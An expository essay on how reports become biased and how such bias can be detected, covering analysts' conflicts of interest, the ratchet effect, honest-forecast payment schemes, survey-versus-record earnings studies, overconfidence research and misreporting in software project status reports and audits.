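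*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models a market in which some stock analysts want to inform investors, others have conflicting interests, and investors can't tell which is which. Any doubt about analysts' motives makes full disclosure impossible and can lead to coarse categories like those brokerages use. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can make bad news believable but never good news, because an analyst with a motive to promote the stock would also report good news.

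Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many situations both sides do better if the reporter's bias is not disclosed. Suppose, for example, that half of the branch managers want 25 units more than demand and half want 25 units less. If head office knows each manager's bias, the reports are worthless. Head office then sends everyone 50 units and typically misses demand by 29.

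Now suppose head office doesn't know which managers lean which way. Managers who lean upward say "high" whenever demand is above 25, but those who lean downward say it only when demand is above 75. "High" now carries information, so head office responds to it with about 69 units and to "low" with about 31. Its typical miss falls to 22 units, and the managers also get closer to what they want.

The remaining errors partly cancel across branches. Branches with upward-leaning managers get about 9 units too many on average and the others get about 9 too few, so the total is right. Secrecy gives head office better decisions overall, but it also systematically transfers stock between branches. Disclosure would end the transfer, but head office would lose the information in the managers' reports.

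Li and Madarász's result doesn't justify secrecy in general. The version with biases in unknown directions assumes that the expert always knows the truth and that the bias isn't too large, as Li and Liu (2022) explain in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*. Li and Liu study experts who can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Disclosing such an expert's bias helps the decision maker if the expert is always informed, but hurts if the bias is small and the expert probably knows nothing, because the decision maker then reads too much into silence. A decision maker who knows that a silent expert leans upward will suspect bad news, even if the expert knows nothing.

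### Bids and targets

Competition for funds rewards optimism. A team that promises more, or promises it sooner, is more likely to get the money, and the money is spent by the time the results come in. Once a team has its funding, it may benefit from understating what it can do. If head office bases next year's target on the team's capacity, admitting to spare capacity makes the target harder. The team may also ask for more staff or money than the work needs. Both practices create budget slack, a margin that makes the plan easier to meet.

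Suppose two divisions can each deliver 100 units. One is bidding for a new budget and promises 120, while the other is negotiating its annual target and says it can deliver only 80, so the average of their forecasts is correct at 100. Next year their situations may be reversed, so a record of each manager's past errors could mislead head office unless it also includes the purpose of each forecast.

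The pressure to understate is strongest when targets rise with past performance, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, its target is 100, and its manager earns $1,000 for every unit above target. If each year's output becomes the next year's target, a manager who runs at full capacity for ten years earns $20,000 in the first year and nothing after. A manager who makes 100 units a year for nine years and 120 in the tenth earns the same $20,000 for much less effort.

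In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model a central planner who can change a firm's incentive scheme after seeing its first year's output. They note that earlier work by Martin Weitzman assumed the planner commits to a scheme in advance, which they think planners rarely do in practice. In their model, a productive firm profits from looking unproductive, because the planner offers better terms to firms it believes are weak. To get the firm to reveal its capacity, the planner may have to pay a larger bonus per unit in the first year than would otherwise make sense.

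Rising targets don't prove that managers are holding back. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys to study high-level managers and executives. Targets rose after good years, but managers then tended to find them easier to reach. This could happen if a growing market raised a division's potential from 100 to 120 and head office raised the target only to 110. Matějka and colleagues therefore reject the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern of easier targets was clearest where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance and where long-term commitments were more credible. The result is weaker evidence about junior staff or firms that can't make credible promises.

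Head office can also weaken the link between a manager's results and that manager's future target by taking account of how employees in similar roles perform. A five-year study of a company with hundreds of branches, described by the business school IESE (2015), found that targets work best when set this way.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Some payment schemes make truthful reporting the most profitable choice. For example, a firm can pay each team $10,000 minus $10,000 times the team's Brier score. A team with a 60% chance of finishing on time then maximizes its expected pay by reporting 60%, and misstating the chance by 20 percentage points costs it $400 on average.

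The scheme fails if the forecast also affects something else the team wants. If each point of stated confidence brings in $40 of additional funding, the team does best to say 80%. For a team that wants a rescue crew, each point of stated pessimism might be worth $40, and its best answer is 40%. The cheerful and gloomy teams in the firm whose average was exactly right gave these same forecasts, but here both groups know the true odds. In general, the best amount of shading is the outside gain per unit of stated probability divided by twice the size of the bonus. Raising the bonus to $40,000 would cut the shading from 20 points to 5, but no bonus would eliminate it.

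Soviet planners used a different method, which Freixas and colleagues call the new Soviet incentive scheme. The planner proposes a tentative target and the manager replies with a forecast. Suppose the tentative target is 100 units and the manager earns $2,000 for each unit by which the forecast exceeds it. Output above the forecast earns another $1,000 per unit, and output below it costs $3,000 per unit. A manager who knows that the factory will make 120 units faces these choices:

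| Forecast | Pay for the forecast | Adjustment for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | $20,000 | +$10,000 | $30,000 |
| 120 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| 130 | $60,000 | −$30,000 | $30,000 |

An honest forecast earns the manager the most here, but only because the manager is certain of the output. If output were uncertain, the most profitable forecast at these rates would be the median, which the factory is as likely to beat as to miss. If the penalty for a shortfall were $5,000, the best forecast would be one the factory has a three in four chance of beating. At $2,500, it would be one the factory has a two in three chance of missing. Two managers with the same beliefs could therefore report in opposite directions because their contracts differ.

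The ratchet can also undo the scheme. If this year's output becomes next year's tentative target, an extra unit that the manager forecasts and delivers earns $2,000 now and costs $2,000 a year later. The planner can avoid this by fixing future terms in advance, but only if the manager believes the planner will keep them. A planner who discovers that a factory can easily make 120 units will be tempted to change the terms.

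### Deliberate shading and honest misjudgment

Forecasts can be too high even when nobody inflates them. Suppose ten equally good projects compete for one grant, and each team's honest estimate of its project's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The funder picks the highest estimate, which will be about 15 too high on average. An auditor who looked only at funded projects would find that their estimates were consistently too high and might suspect the teams of lying.

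A person's motive is easier to infer when they make two kinds of statement with different rewards. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared stock analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be optimistic in both. A strategic analyst has reason to pair a glowing recommendation, which small investors tend to take at face value, with a modest earnings forecast that the company can beat.

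Analysts whose banks had recently underwritten a company's shares made more pessimistic forecasts for the stock when their recommendations on the same day were more optimistic. Other analysts did not show this pattern. It is stronger evidence that analysts strategically shade their reports than favorable recommendations alone, since a bank might win underwriting business because its analyst sincerely admires the company. Averaging an analyst's optimism across recommendations and forecasts would hide the pattern.

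Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimate that more than half of all analysts distort strategically at least some of the time. Some mismatches between a recommendation and a forecast will arise by chance, so repeated mismatches are better evidence of strategy. Analysts who had distorted their advice on a stock did so at the next opportunity 62% of the time, compared with 49% for analysts who had not.

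A reader needs to know the motive behind a stable error to prevent it, but not to correct it. If someone's reports always run 10 too high, subtracting 10 works whether they are lying or optimistic. Feedback on past mistakes can help an honest optimist, but it may only teach a strategic reporter how much the reader can detect.

An organization that controls the incentives can separate the motives with an experiment. It could assure some teams, chosen at random, that their forecasts won't affect their funding. Suppose both these teams and the rest finish on time 60% of the time, but the assured teams forecast 70% on average and the rest forecast 80%. If the assured teams believe what they were told, the funding incentive accounts for about 10 points of the 20-point overstatement, and the other 10 remain without it.

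## Self-reports checked against records

Few organizations can run an experiment like that one, but many keep records that show afterwards whether a report was right. For decades, survey researchers have compared what people say about their phone use or pay with phone logs or payroll files. The comparison reveals the reporting error only if the record is correct.

### Phone use and phone logs

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that asked people how much they used their phones or other digital media and also logged their actual use. They were able to compare the average self-report with the average log in 49 cases, from 30 studies with 17,523 participants. Only three of the average self-reports were within 5% of the log. Of the others, 23 were too high and 23 were too low.

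These figures count study averages, not people. Suppose ten people each use their phones for 100 minutes a day, and nine of them report 90 minutes while one reports 300. The average report is 111 minutes, so the study counts as one in which people overstate, although nine of the ten understated. A study's average can also fall within 5% of the logged average because overstatements and understatements cancel out. Parry and colleagues blur the distinction between averages and individual reports when they write in their discussion that less than 10% of "self-reports" fall within 5% of the logged value.

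Across all 49 comparisons, the average self-report was 1.21 times the logged figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.54. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 6% understatement to a 54% overstatement, and the even split between studies with high self-reports and studies with low ones doesn't establish that the errors average out to zero. In one study of 45 people, the average report was 73 minutes and the average log was 4 minutes, but excluding that study only lowers the ratio to 1.18.

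The studies disagreed with each other far more than chance would explain. Some of the disagreement may come from what people were asked to report. They tended to overstate how long they used a device and to understate volume, such as the number of texts, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Parry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between self-reports and logs in a larger set of 66 comparisons, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.42. A shared bias can't explain such a low correlation, because if everyone reported exactly double their true use, the correlation would be perfect. People's errors must therefore differ a good deal, but Parry and colleagues leave open whether the differences are random or systematic. They also warn that the logs have faults. For example, some trackers count background activity as use, which would make a phone owner who reports accurately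 appear to understate.

### High earners and low earners

Economists who study pay have had similar doubts about the records, and have abandoned much of what they believed as a result. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) matched two years of answers to the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, with the payroll records that employers file with Social Security. Its main sample had 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households.

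Errors were measured against payroll records, which were assumed to be correct. Among people whose pay fell below the maximum that the records could show, the average error was close to zero, and more than 40% of the answers were within 2.5% of the record. But some answers were far off, and the standard deviation of the men's errors was about a third of their pay. Men with high recorded pay tended to understate it, while men with low recorded pay tended to overstate it, a pattern called mean reversion. The correlation between error and recorded pay was more negative than −0.40 for men in both years and close to zero for women.

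According to *Reconciling Reports* (Jenkins and Rios-Avila, 2021), the usual explanation is embarrassment. Low earners overstate their pay because they are ashamed of it, and high earners understate theirs because they don't want to disclose it to a stranger. If this is right, the errors in earnings surveys roughly cancel in the average, but they make the gap between high and low earners look too narrow.

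### What a faulty record does to honest reports

Suppose everyone earns 100 and says so, but half of the records are 10 too high and the other half are 10 too low. An analyst who trusts the records and sorts people by them will see this:

| Record | True pay | Report | Report minus record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | +10 |

Every report is correct, but the "high earners" appear to understate their pay by 10 and the "low earners" appear to overstate it by 10. The average error is zero, and the results look exactly like those of a group with opposite biases that cancel.

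The same thing happens to a lesser degree when people's true pay differs. If true pay has a standard deviation of 20 and the record errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the records is 400 + 100 = 500, and only four fifths of it reflects real differences in pay. People whose records are 50 above average actually earn about 40 above average. When they report their pay accurately, they appear to understate it by about 10. On a graph of reports against records, the slope is 0.8 instead of 1.

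Bound and Krueger conceded that random errors in the payroll records would produce a spurious negative correlation, but they pointed out that women showed almost no correlation and that there was no obvious reason for women's records to be more accurate than men's. They also found that the survey was about equally reliable for men who had worked for only one employer, whose records should be especially good. These replies are reasonable but indirect, since neither measures how often the records are wrong.

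Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, used Swedish data on people aged 50 and over and allowed for some survey answers having been matched with the wrong person's record. Even a few such mismatches can badly distort the results, because a stranger's pay may be very different from the respondent's. When they allowed for more kinds of error, they found that the mean reversion "largely goes away".

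Jenkins and Rios-Avila went further by allowing for errors in correctly matched records. They compared 5,971 UK employees' survey answers for 2011/12 with the year-end returns that employers sent to the tax authority. In their model, a survey answer may be right or wrong, and a record may be right, wrong or somebody else's. Nobody can observe which applies to a given person, so the model estimates how common each combination is from the overall pattern of gaps between the two figures. It assumes that true pay and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that both figures are correct when they agree to within about half a percent, as 3.4% of the pairs did.

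Before any correction, the slope of survey answers against records was 0.79, close to the 0.8 in the example with honest reporters. In the corrected model, mean reversion was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. (On this scale, −0.10 would mean that someone who earns 10% more than average understates their earnings by about 1%.) The model estimates that about 32% of the correctly matched records contain errors and that 3% of all records are matched to the wrong person. Survey answers contained errors much more often, but those errors were typically about a quarter as large, so the survey was more reliable than the records. People who showed the interviewer a payslip had survey errors about half as large as those who didn't, which suggests that the model's estimates of survey error reflect real differences in accuracy.

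In *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak (2025) linked the US Current Population Survey to Social Security earnings records for 1996 to 2019. When they took the records as true, they found the familiar mean reversion, with slopes between 0.77 and 0.90. Their preferred method replaces each person's record with the pay that the records predict for people with the same education, experience, race and city size. Random errors in the records average out across a large group of similar people, so they no longer flatten the slope. This method gave a slope of about 1. In a separate model, like the one for the UK, they estimated that about 5% of the records belonged to the wrong person and about 35% contained some error.

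However, the prediction method can miss errors in how people report temporary changes in pay. Suppose overtime raises a worker's pay from 100 to 120 for one year, and the worker reports 106. Education doesn't predict the overtime, so this kind of understatement leaves the slope at 1. Such errors may be common. Schmillen, Umkehrer and von Wachter (2024), in *Measurement error in longitudinal earnings data*, estimate that German employees leave out about 70% of the temporary ups and downs in their pay, as this worker does.

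### Evidence from Germany

Most of the recent evidence for mean reversion comes from Germany. Schmillen and colleagues compared a household survey with social security records and found correlations of −0.19 to −0.31 between reporting error and recorded pay. Martin, Stabenow and Trede (2024), in *Measurement Error in Earnings*, used pension records and found that understatement was especially common above the median and overstatement below it. Caliendo, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages*, also found mean reversion, and individual characteristics explained little of it.

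Noisy records could produce all of these patterns, but they could not so easily explain why average survey wages in Germany are also lower than the records. The shortfall was 7% in Caliendo and colleagues' data, and Schmillen and colleagues found average shortfalls of 5.4% for men and 7.3% for women. Purely random errors in the records would not shift the average. Part of the shortfall arises because respondents were told to leave out one-time payments that the records include. But only about 30% of respondents received such payments, and they averaged 6% of annual earnings, so they would account for only about 2 points. In these surveys, then, overstatement only partly offsets understatement.

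*We Might Both Be Wrong* (Martin, 2025) provides the best evidence that some mean reversion is real. It applied the UK model to 33,690 pairs of German survey answers and pension records. Even allowing for errors in both sources, the mean reversion was between −0.057 and −0.074 and statistically significant in every version. At that rate, someone who earns twice the average understates their earnings by about 4–5% more than someone on average pay. An uncorrected slope of 0.8 would imply 13%.

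So the two sides differ less than they seem to. Martin gives Kapteyn and Ypma's estimate as −0.113, which is larger than any of the German ones. Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, describe that same Swedish result as negligible. They fitted one model to Austrian and UK data and found even smaller mean reversion, −0.012 and 0.007, with neither estimate distinguishable from zero.

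All of these models are somewhat fragile. Martin varied how close the two figures had to be before the model counted both as correct. Under most of the cutoffs, 14–15% of the correctly matched records contained an error. Under two others, including the one Jenkins and Rios-Avila used, the share fell to 0.04%. Jenkins and Rios-Avila had already reported some fragility of this kind in Kapteyn and Ypma's model in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings* (2020).

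Another weakness is that most of these studies cover only people who let researchers see their records. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, found that they are not a random sample. In the UK data, 65% of employees agreed. But Austria doesn't ask for consent, and the Austrian estimate is also close to zero.

So the large opposite biases in the early studies probably came more from faulty records than from embarrassed respondents. A small bias toward the middle may well be real, at least in Germany.

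### Telling lasting bias from noise

A single comparison can't show whether a person who overstated this time will do so again. With several reports from each person, the analyst can check people the same way as groups of answers, by classifying each person as an overstater or understater on half of their reports and measuring their errors on the other half.

Suppose each person files 16 reports, and each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. An analyst labels people "overstaters" if their average error on the first eight reports is positive. The table shows the overstaters' average errors if nobody has a lasting bias, and if half the people report 10 too high on average and the other half 10 too low.

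| | First eight reports (used to classify) | Other eight reports |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting biases | +5.6 | 0 |
| Biases of +10 and −10 | +10.5 | +8.4 |

The understaters' figures are the same with the signs reversed. On the first eight reports, both populations seem to contain people with opposite biases, but on the other eight, only the second population does. The result of 8.4 is below the true 10 because about 8% of the people are put in the wrong group by chance. Longer series of reports would reduce this gap.

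The earnings studies allow a similar check that compares years instead of halves. Bound and Krueger found that people's errors in one year correlated with their errors in the next at 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women. With only two years of data, they couldn't tell a permanent bias from an error that fades slowly. Schmillen and colleagues had four waves of the German survey, and errors three waves apart still correlated at 0.16 for men and 0.31 for women. They attribute 56–63% of the variance in errors to noise, 31–34% to lasting differences between people, and 6–13% to the temporary pay that people leave out. The lasting differences have a standard deviation of about 11% of pay, so a fair number of people consistently report higher or lower than others do.

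Splitting by year also tests whether the mean reversion is real. A chance error in one year's record is unrelated to the next year's record, so random errors can't create a correlation between pay recorded in one year and reporting errors in another. In Schmillen and colleagues' data, that correlation was weaker than the one within a single year but still negative, ranging from −0.09 to −0.26.

Bound and Krueger's figures are harder to interpret because nearly half of the men earned more than the maximum the payroll records could show, and Bound and Krueger had to estimate the missing part of the pattern. For all the men, the correlation across years comes to about −0.26, compared with −0.42 to −0.46 within a year. Among the men below that maximum, the correlation across years was only about −0.1.

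Repeating the comparison doesn't help if the record is wrong in the same way every time. An honest person will seem to overstate every time if the payroll file always omits their cash job or a tracker misses the same app every week. Schmillen and colleagues assume that their records are correct, so some of the lasting differences they found between people could come from persistent errors in the records.

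### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

Test scores are records too, and luck affects them. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humor, grammar and logic and asked how well they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best students placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to notice that they lack it.

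Luck on a test can produce a mild version of this pattern. If all students know 70% of the material and say so, those who happen to score 60% on a 20-question test look overconfident by 10 points, and those who score 80% look underconfident by 10.

Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 50 percentile points by itself. But suppose all students also place themselves at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, then overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter underestimate themselves by more than 20. This pattern can arise without weak students being worse judges of themselves than strong ones, as long as students generally feel above average and their estimates are only weakly related to their scores. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made essentially this argument in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), and the lopsided errors in their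 data disappeared when they statistically removed either factor.

In a reply published the same year, Kruger and Dunning argued that Krueger and Mueller's tests were too unreliable to settle the matter. They also pointed to one of their original experiments, in which a short lesson in logic made low scorers more realistic about how they had done, a result that is hard to explain by luck in the scores.

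Later studies have tested the claim that low scorers are worse at judging their own ability. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results and found little sign that low scorers' estimates were less accurate. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths found support for the claim in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021). They showed that noise and prior beliefs can produce the pattern, but a model in which low scorers were also less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones fitted the data better.

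Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who has to use the self-ratings. If weak and strong candidates both say "65th percentile", the weak ones are overstating their ability whatever the cause, and an employer who hires on self-ratings will make mistakes. The only part of the apparent error that isn't real is the part that comes from luck in the test, and a second test will remove it.

### Hard questions and easy ones

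People often seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and tests of AI models have found a similar pattern. If the effect is real, a quiz that mixes hard and easy questions can make people look well calibrated overall even though they misjudge their accuracy on both kinds.

Sorting questions by how many people got them right can also create this pattern. Suppose every question in a quiz is one that 75% of people would get right, and everyone is 75% sure of every answer. If 20 people take the quiz, the share of correct answers will vary by about 10 points from question to question. People will look overconfident on a question that 65% got right, which seems hard, and underconfident on one that 85% got right, which seems easy. Researchers can avoid this by using one group of people to determine which questions are hard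 and measuring overconfidence in another group.

Sorting by confidence instead of difficulty has the same problem. If people who should be 75% sure say 65% or 85% at random, those who say 85% are overconfident by 10 points and those who say 65% are underconfident by 10. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that the same judgments can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how the analyst sorts them. Here the errors are noise rather than bias, but they do matter to anyone who relies on a single statement, because an answer given with 85% confidence is right only 75% of the time.

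The confidence scale also distorts the results. With two possible answers, confidence can't sensibly go below 50%, since a guess is right half the time. On a trick question that only 40% of people get right, even those who admit to guessing count as overconfident. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed studies of this kind in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000) and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they controlled for the ends of the scale and for the built-in link between difficulty and the usual measure of overconfidence.

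There is still good reason to expect a real effect when people estimate their score on a whole test. Don Moore and Paul Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), argue that people have imperfect information about their own performance, so they rely partly on what they expected. Someone who expects to score 70% and gives that expectation half the weight will guess 60% after scoring 50%, and 80% after scoring 90%. No amount of retesting would remove these errors. But because they run in opposite directions, the person's average estimate over many tests could be exactly right.

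In *Overconfidence* (1999), Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues reported three experiments designed to separate real effects from those that any imperfect judgment produces. Overconfidence varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty. It was slight when people chose between two answers and large when they gave a range they thought contained the true figure. Some people were also consistently more overconfident than others.

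## Status reports inside organizations

Most people in those experiments had little to gain by misleading a researcher, but a project manager reporting to an executive may have a good deal to gain. There is also seldom a payroll file or phone log to check the manager's report against. Most research on such reports covers software projects, where even an honest manager can struggle to say how much of the work is done.

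In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 software project managers. The managers deliberately shaded their reports 60% of the time, at least twice as often optimistically as pessimistically. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would be honest, at least 40 too optimistic and at most 20 too pessimistic.

The 60% figure is best read as an estimate based on what managers said about themselves. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), a research paper, describes a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and the sample of managers, and it applies the figure only to high-risk projects. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), an article for executives by the same four people, describes a review of the managers'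 records, which sounds as if someone had checked the reports.

*Effect of Senior Managers' Characteristics on Project Manager's Reporting Tendencies* (Jang and Oh, 2012) also summarizes the reasons the managers gave. Some optimists feared that an executive who heard bad news would send someone to watch over the project. Others didn't want to disappoint their superiors, or believed they would solve the problem before it mattered. Pessimists mostly wanted to secure resources or lower expectations, which is the same practice as building slack into a budget. Optimistic reports more often served the manager, while pessimistic reports more often served the project, although a manager also benefits from a comfortable deadline.

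### Misjudging a project and then shading the report

A status report can go wrong at two points. The manager may misjudge how the project is doing, and may then shade what they tell the executive. Snow and Keil (2002) modeled these two stages in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002) calls the combined effect "distortion" and concludes that it can be very large and depends heavily on how much the manager shades the report.

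That version covered only managers who make a project look better than they think it is. Snow and colleagues added pessimistic shading. A manager who thinks a project is healthier than it is, and then shades the report downward, may report its true status because the two errors offset each other. They estimated that about 10–15% of biased reports are accurate by accident in this way.

An example with invented numbers shows why the share is so low. Suppose 100 projects are all in moderate trouble, so the correct report is yellow on a scale of green, yellow and red. Managers judge 70 of them correctly and think the other 30 are green. In both groups, 40% of managers honestly report what they believe, 40% try to report one color better and 20% report one color worse.

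| | Manager thinks yellow (70 projects) | Manager thinks green (30 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 28 yellow (correct) | 12 green |
| Shades upward | 28 green | 12 green (there is no better color) |
| Shades downward | 14 red | 6 yellow (correct) |

Shading changes 48 reports. It corrects 6 of them (12.5%) and spoils the other 42, which would have been right, so the number of correct reports falls from 70 to 34. Yet if green counts as one step too high and red as one step too low, the average error rises only from 0.30 to 0.38 of a step.

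*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* also suggests that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offsets their misjudgments. That isn't true in the example, where downward shaders are right 30% of the time, honest managers 70% of the time, and upward shaders never. The pessimists would be more accurate than the honest managers only if most managers judged their projects too favorably. If managers thought 70 of the projects were green and only 30 yellow, the downward shaders would be right 70% of the time and the honest ones 30%. So the advice depends on how often managers judge their projects too favorably, and the article gives no figure for that. Pessimists' reports would also become less accurate if their judgment improved, because shading a correct judgment downward produces a false alarm.

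### What managers admit to

Two larger surveys had conflicting results on which kind of shading does more damage. In 2009 Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers and found that optimistic shading made reports worse, but reported no such effect for pessimistic shading. Jang and Oh extended that study with 257 managers in South Korea and found that most of the harm came from pessimists.

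| | Effect on report quality | Effect on project performance |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic shading | −0.105 | 0.022 (not significant) |
| Pessimistic shading | −0.419 | −0.159 |

Each number is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in shading when the other factors in the model are held constant. The −0.105 is fragile. It was significant in Jang and Oh's one-sided test but would narrowly fail the usual two-sided test. The plain correlation between optimistic shading and report quality was −0.001, so the effect appears only when the model includes pessimistic shading.

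It isn't clear why the two surveys disagree. Jang and Oh left out managers who worked for the client, so their sample consists largely of contractors, who may have different reasons to shade their reports pessimistically. Poor project performance could also lead to pessimistic shading rather than result from it. A manager whose project is failing has more bad news to report, and so more chances to exaggerate it, and will also rate the project's performance as low.

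In the Korean survey, all the data on each project came from one manager. Managers used a seven-point scale to show how much they agreed with statements such as that they had reported a problem as smaller than it was. They then rated how timely, accurate and persuasive their reports had been, and how well the project had gone. Someone who is generally pleased with their work will tend to answer all of these questions favorably, which creates correlations between the answers even when the things they measure are unrelated. *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects* (Iacovou, Smith and Thompson, 2005) partly dealt with this problem by surveying people who send status reports and people who receive them in two separate studies. Both groups linked better reports to better outcomes. People who already know that a project failed may still remember its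 reports as worse than they were.

A more basic difficulty is that these surveys rely on people who misreport to describe their misreporting accurately. Suppose that 50 managers in 100 shade upward and 20 shade downward. If only half of the optimists admit it, but all the pessimists do because asking for spare resources seems respectable, the survey will show 25 optimists and 20 pessimists, and the opposite errors will look almost balanced. Managers also can't report misjudgments they never noticed. Jang and Oh acknowledge that they measured how often managers shade but not by how much, and that they left out misjudgment. Without the size of the errors, nobody can calculate from these surveys whether the average report is right.

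In the Korean data, optimistic and pessimistic shading had a correlation of −0.247. It was negative even though differences in frankness should raise it, since a frank manager would admit to both kinds of shading and a guarded one to neither. So some managers do seem to lean one way and some the other, but the correlation is weak and plenty of managers probably do both.

Surveys are more useful for learning under what conditions people shade their reports than how much they shade them. If managers everywhere admit to about half of their shading, a survey can still show which groups shade more. Jang and Oh found more optimistic shading under superiors with more power over the manager's career and the project's resources (a coefficient of 0.296), and slightly more pessimistic shading under superiors whom managers trusted (0.098). The second result seems at odds with a survey described in *The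 Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, which linked lower trust to more misreporting. Perhaps managers feel safer asking a trusted superior for more than they need. *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government systems, found more shading on projects that were large, important or short of controls.

### One correction for everyone

An executive who knows that reports run high on average may be tempted to mark them all down. In 100 reports that match the 2007 figures, 40 are honest, 40 are too high and 20 are too low. If every shaded report is off by 10 points, the average error is +2, so the executive subtracts 2 from each report.

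| | Reports | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 0 | −2 |
| Shaded upward | 40 | +10 | +8 |
| Shaded downward | 20 | −10 | −12 |
| Average signed error | | +2 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 60 | 56 |
| Mean absolute error | | 6.0 | 6.4 |

The average is now exactly right, and the mean squared error has fallen by 4, the square of the average error. But the typical report is further from the truth than before, and the 40 reports that were correct are now wrong. A single correction applied to every report minimizes squared error when it equals the average error, and absolute error when it equals the median error. Here the median error was zero, because 20 reports were too low, 40 were right and 40 were too high, so absolute error is lowest with no correction.

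Even partial knowledge of who leans which way helps much more than knowing the average error. Suppose the executive can pick out the 20 pessimists but can't tell the optimists from the honest managers. Adding 10 to the pessimists' reports corrects them. The other 80 reports are 5 too high on average, and subtracting 5 from each leaves them all off by 5. The mean squared error drops from 60 to 20 and the mean absolute error from 6 to 4. Head office still marks down the honest managers' accurate reports, and once those managers notice, they have a reason to start adding 5.

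*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recommends asking other people close to the project, at different levels of the organization. This is better than trying to correct the status reports, unless those people all answer to the same powerful sponsor.

### Auditing the reports

Some organizations send in auditors instead. Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying this in one US state, where the legislature had created an independent board to oversee IT projects. The state controller could not release money for a major project unless the board certified it. The researchers chose nine of the 37 projects the board was overseeing and interviewed 95 people, some more than once. At that point the board rated eight of the nine projects green, meaning routine, but the researchers found misreporting in eight of the nine.

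Much of the misreporting involved no false statement. One supervisor knew that a training program could not finish by its deadline. The monthly report contained the figures needed to work this out, but the supervisor didn't list the delay as a risk and the auditors didn't do the calculation. Managers on another project kept delivering numbered releases on schedule while quietly leaving out promised functions. A third team declared its project complete and moved about $150,000 of unfinished work into "phase 2" and "phase 3", both too small for the board to oversee. Some agencies reportedly split their projects from the start to stay under the $500,000 threshold for board oversight. An analyst who checked only the dates and labels in these reports might find no errors.

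Other distortions were plainer. One project reported contractors at the budgeted $60 an hour when they actually cost more. An interviewee described projects that kept two sets of books, with real figures for internal use and padded ones for the audit.

Keil and colleagues explain this behavior as a cycle of distrust. Each side acted reasonably given what it believed about the other. Managers thought the board's questions were unfair and didn't help their projects, so they told it as little as possible. The auditors took the thin reports as a sign of incompetence or deceit and asked harder questions, which made the managers even more guarded.

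The cycle was clearest in a public-safety system that had cost more than $25 million over five years and was running in only three of the state's several dozen counties. Years earlier, the board had found out that the agency's chief information officer had hidden a different project from it. Managers now felt that the board singled them out and humiliated them in public meetings, and some admitted to "self-censoring". One board member called them "the biggest bunch of Pollyannas" for promising month after month that a solution was nearly ready.

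But a lower-level manager on the same project also made it look worse than it was. When auditors asked whether there was a schedule for which counties would come next, the manager said no. The team had a planned order and lacked only the dates, but the manager distrusted the auditors and answered as narrowly as possible. Soon the head of the agency was hearing that the project had no schedule. The board eventually withdrew the project's certification and certified only a planning process, which then fell behind as well.

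The evidence doesn't establish that auditing causes misreporting. In the public-safety case, the agency's concealment came before the extra scrutiny. On another project, managers changed how they reported after the auditors threatened an external audit at the agency's expense, and the auditors later eased off. The survey of 91 government professionals also found more shading where controls were missing. The auditors paid little attention to the team that had moved its unfinished work into later phases, because they didn't know about the move. They scrutinized projects whose reports looked bad, and those projects didn't always have the most to hide.

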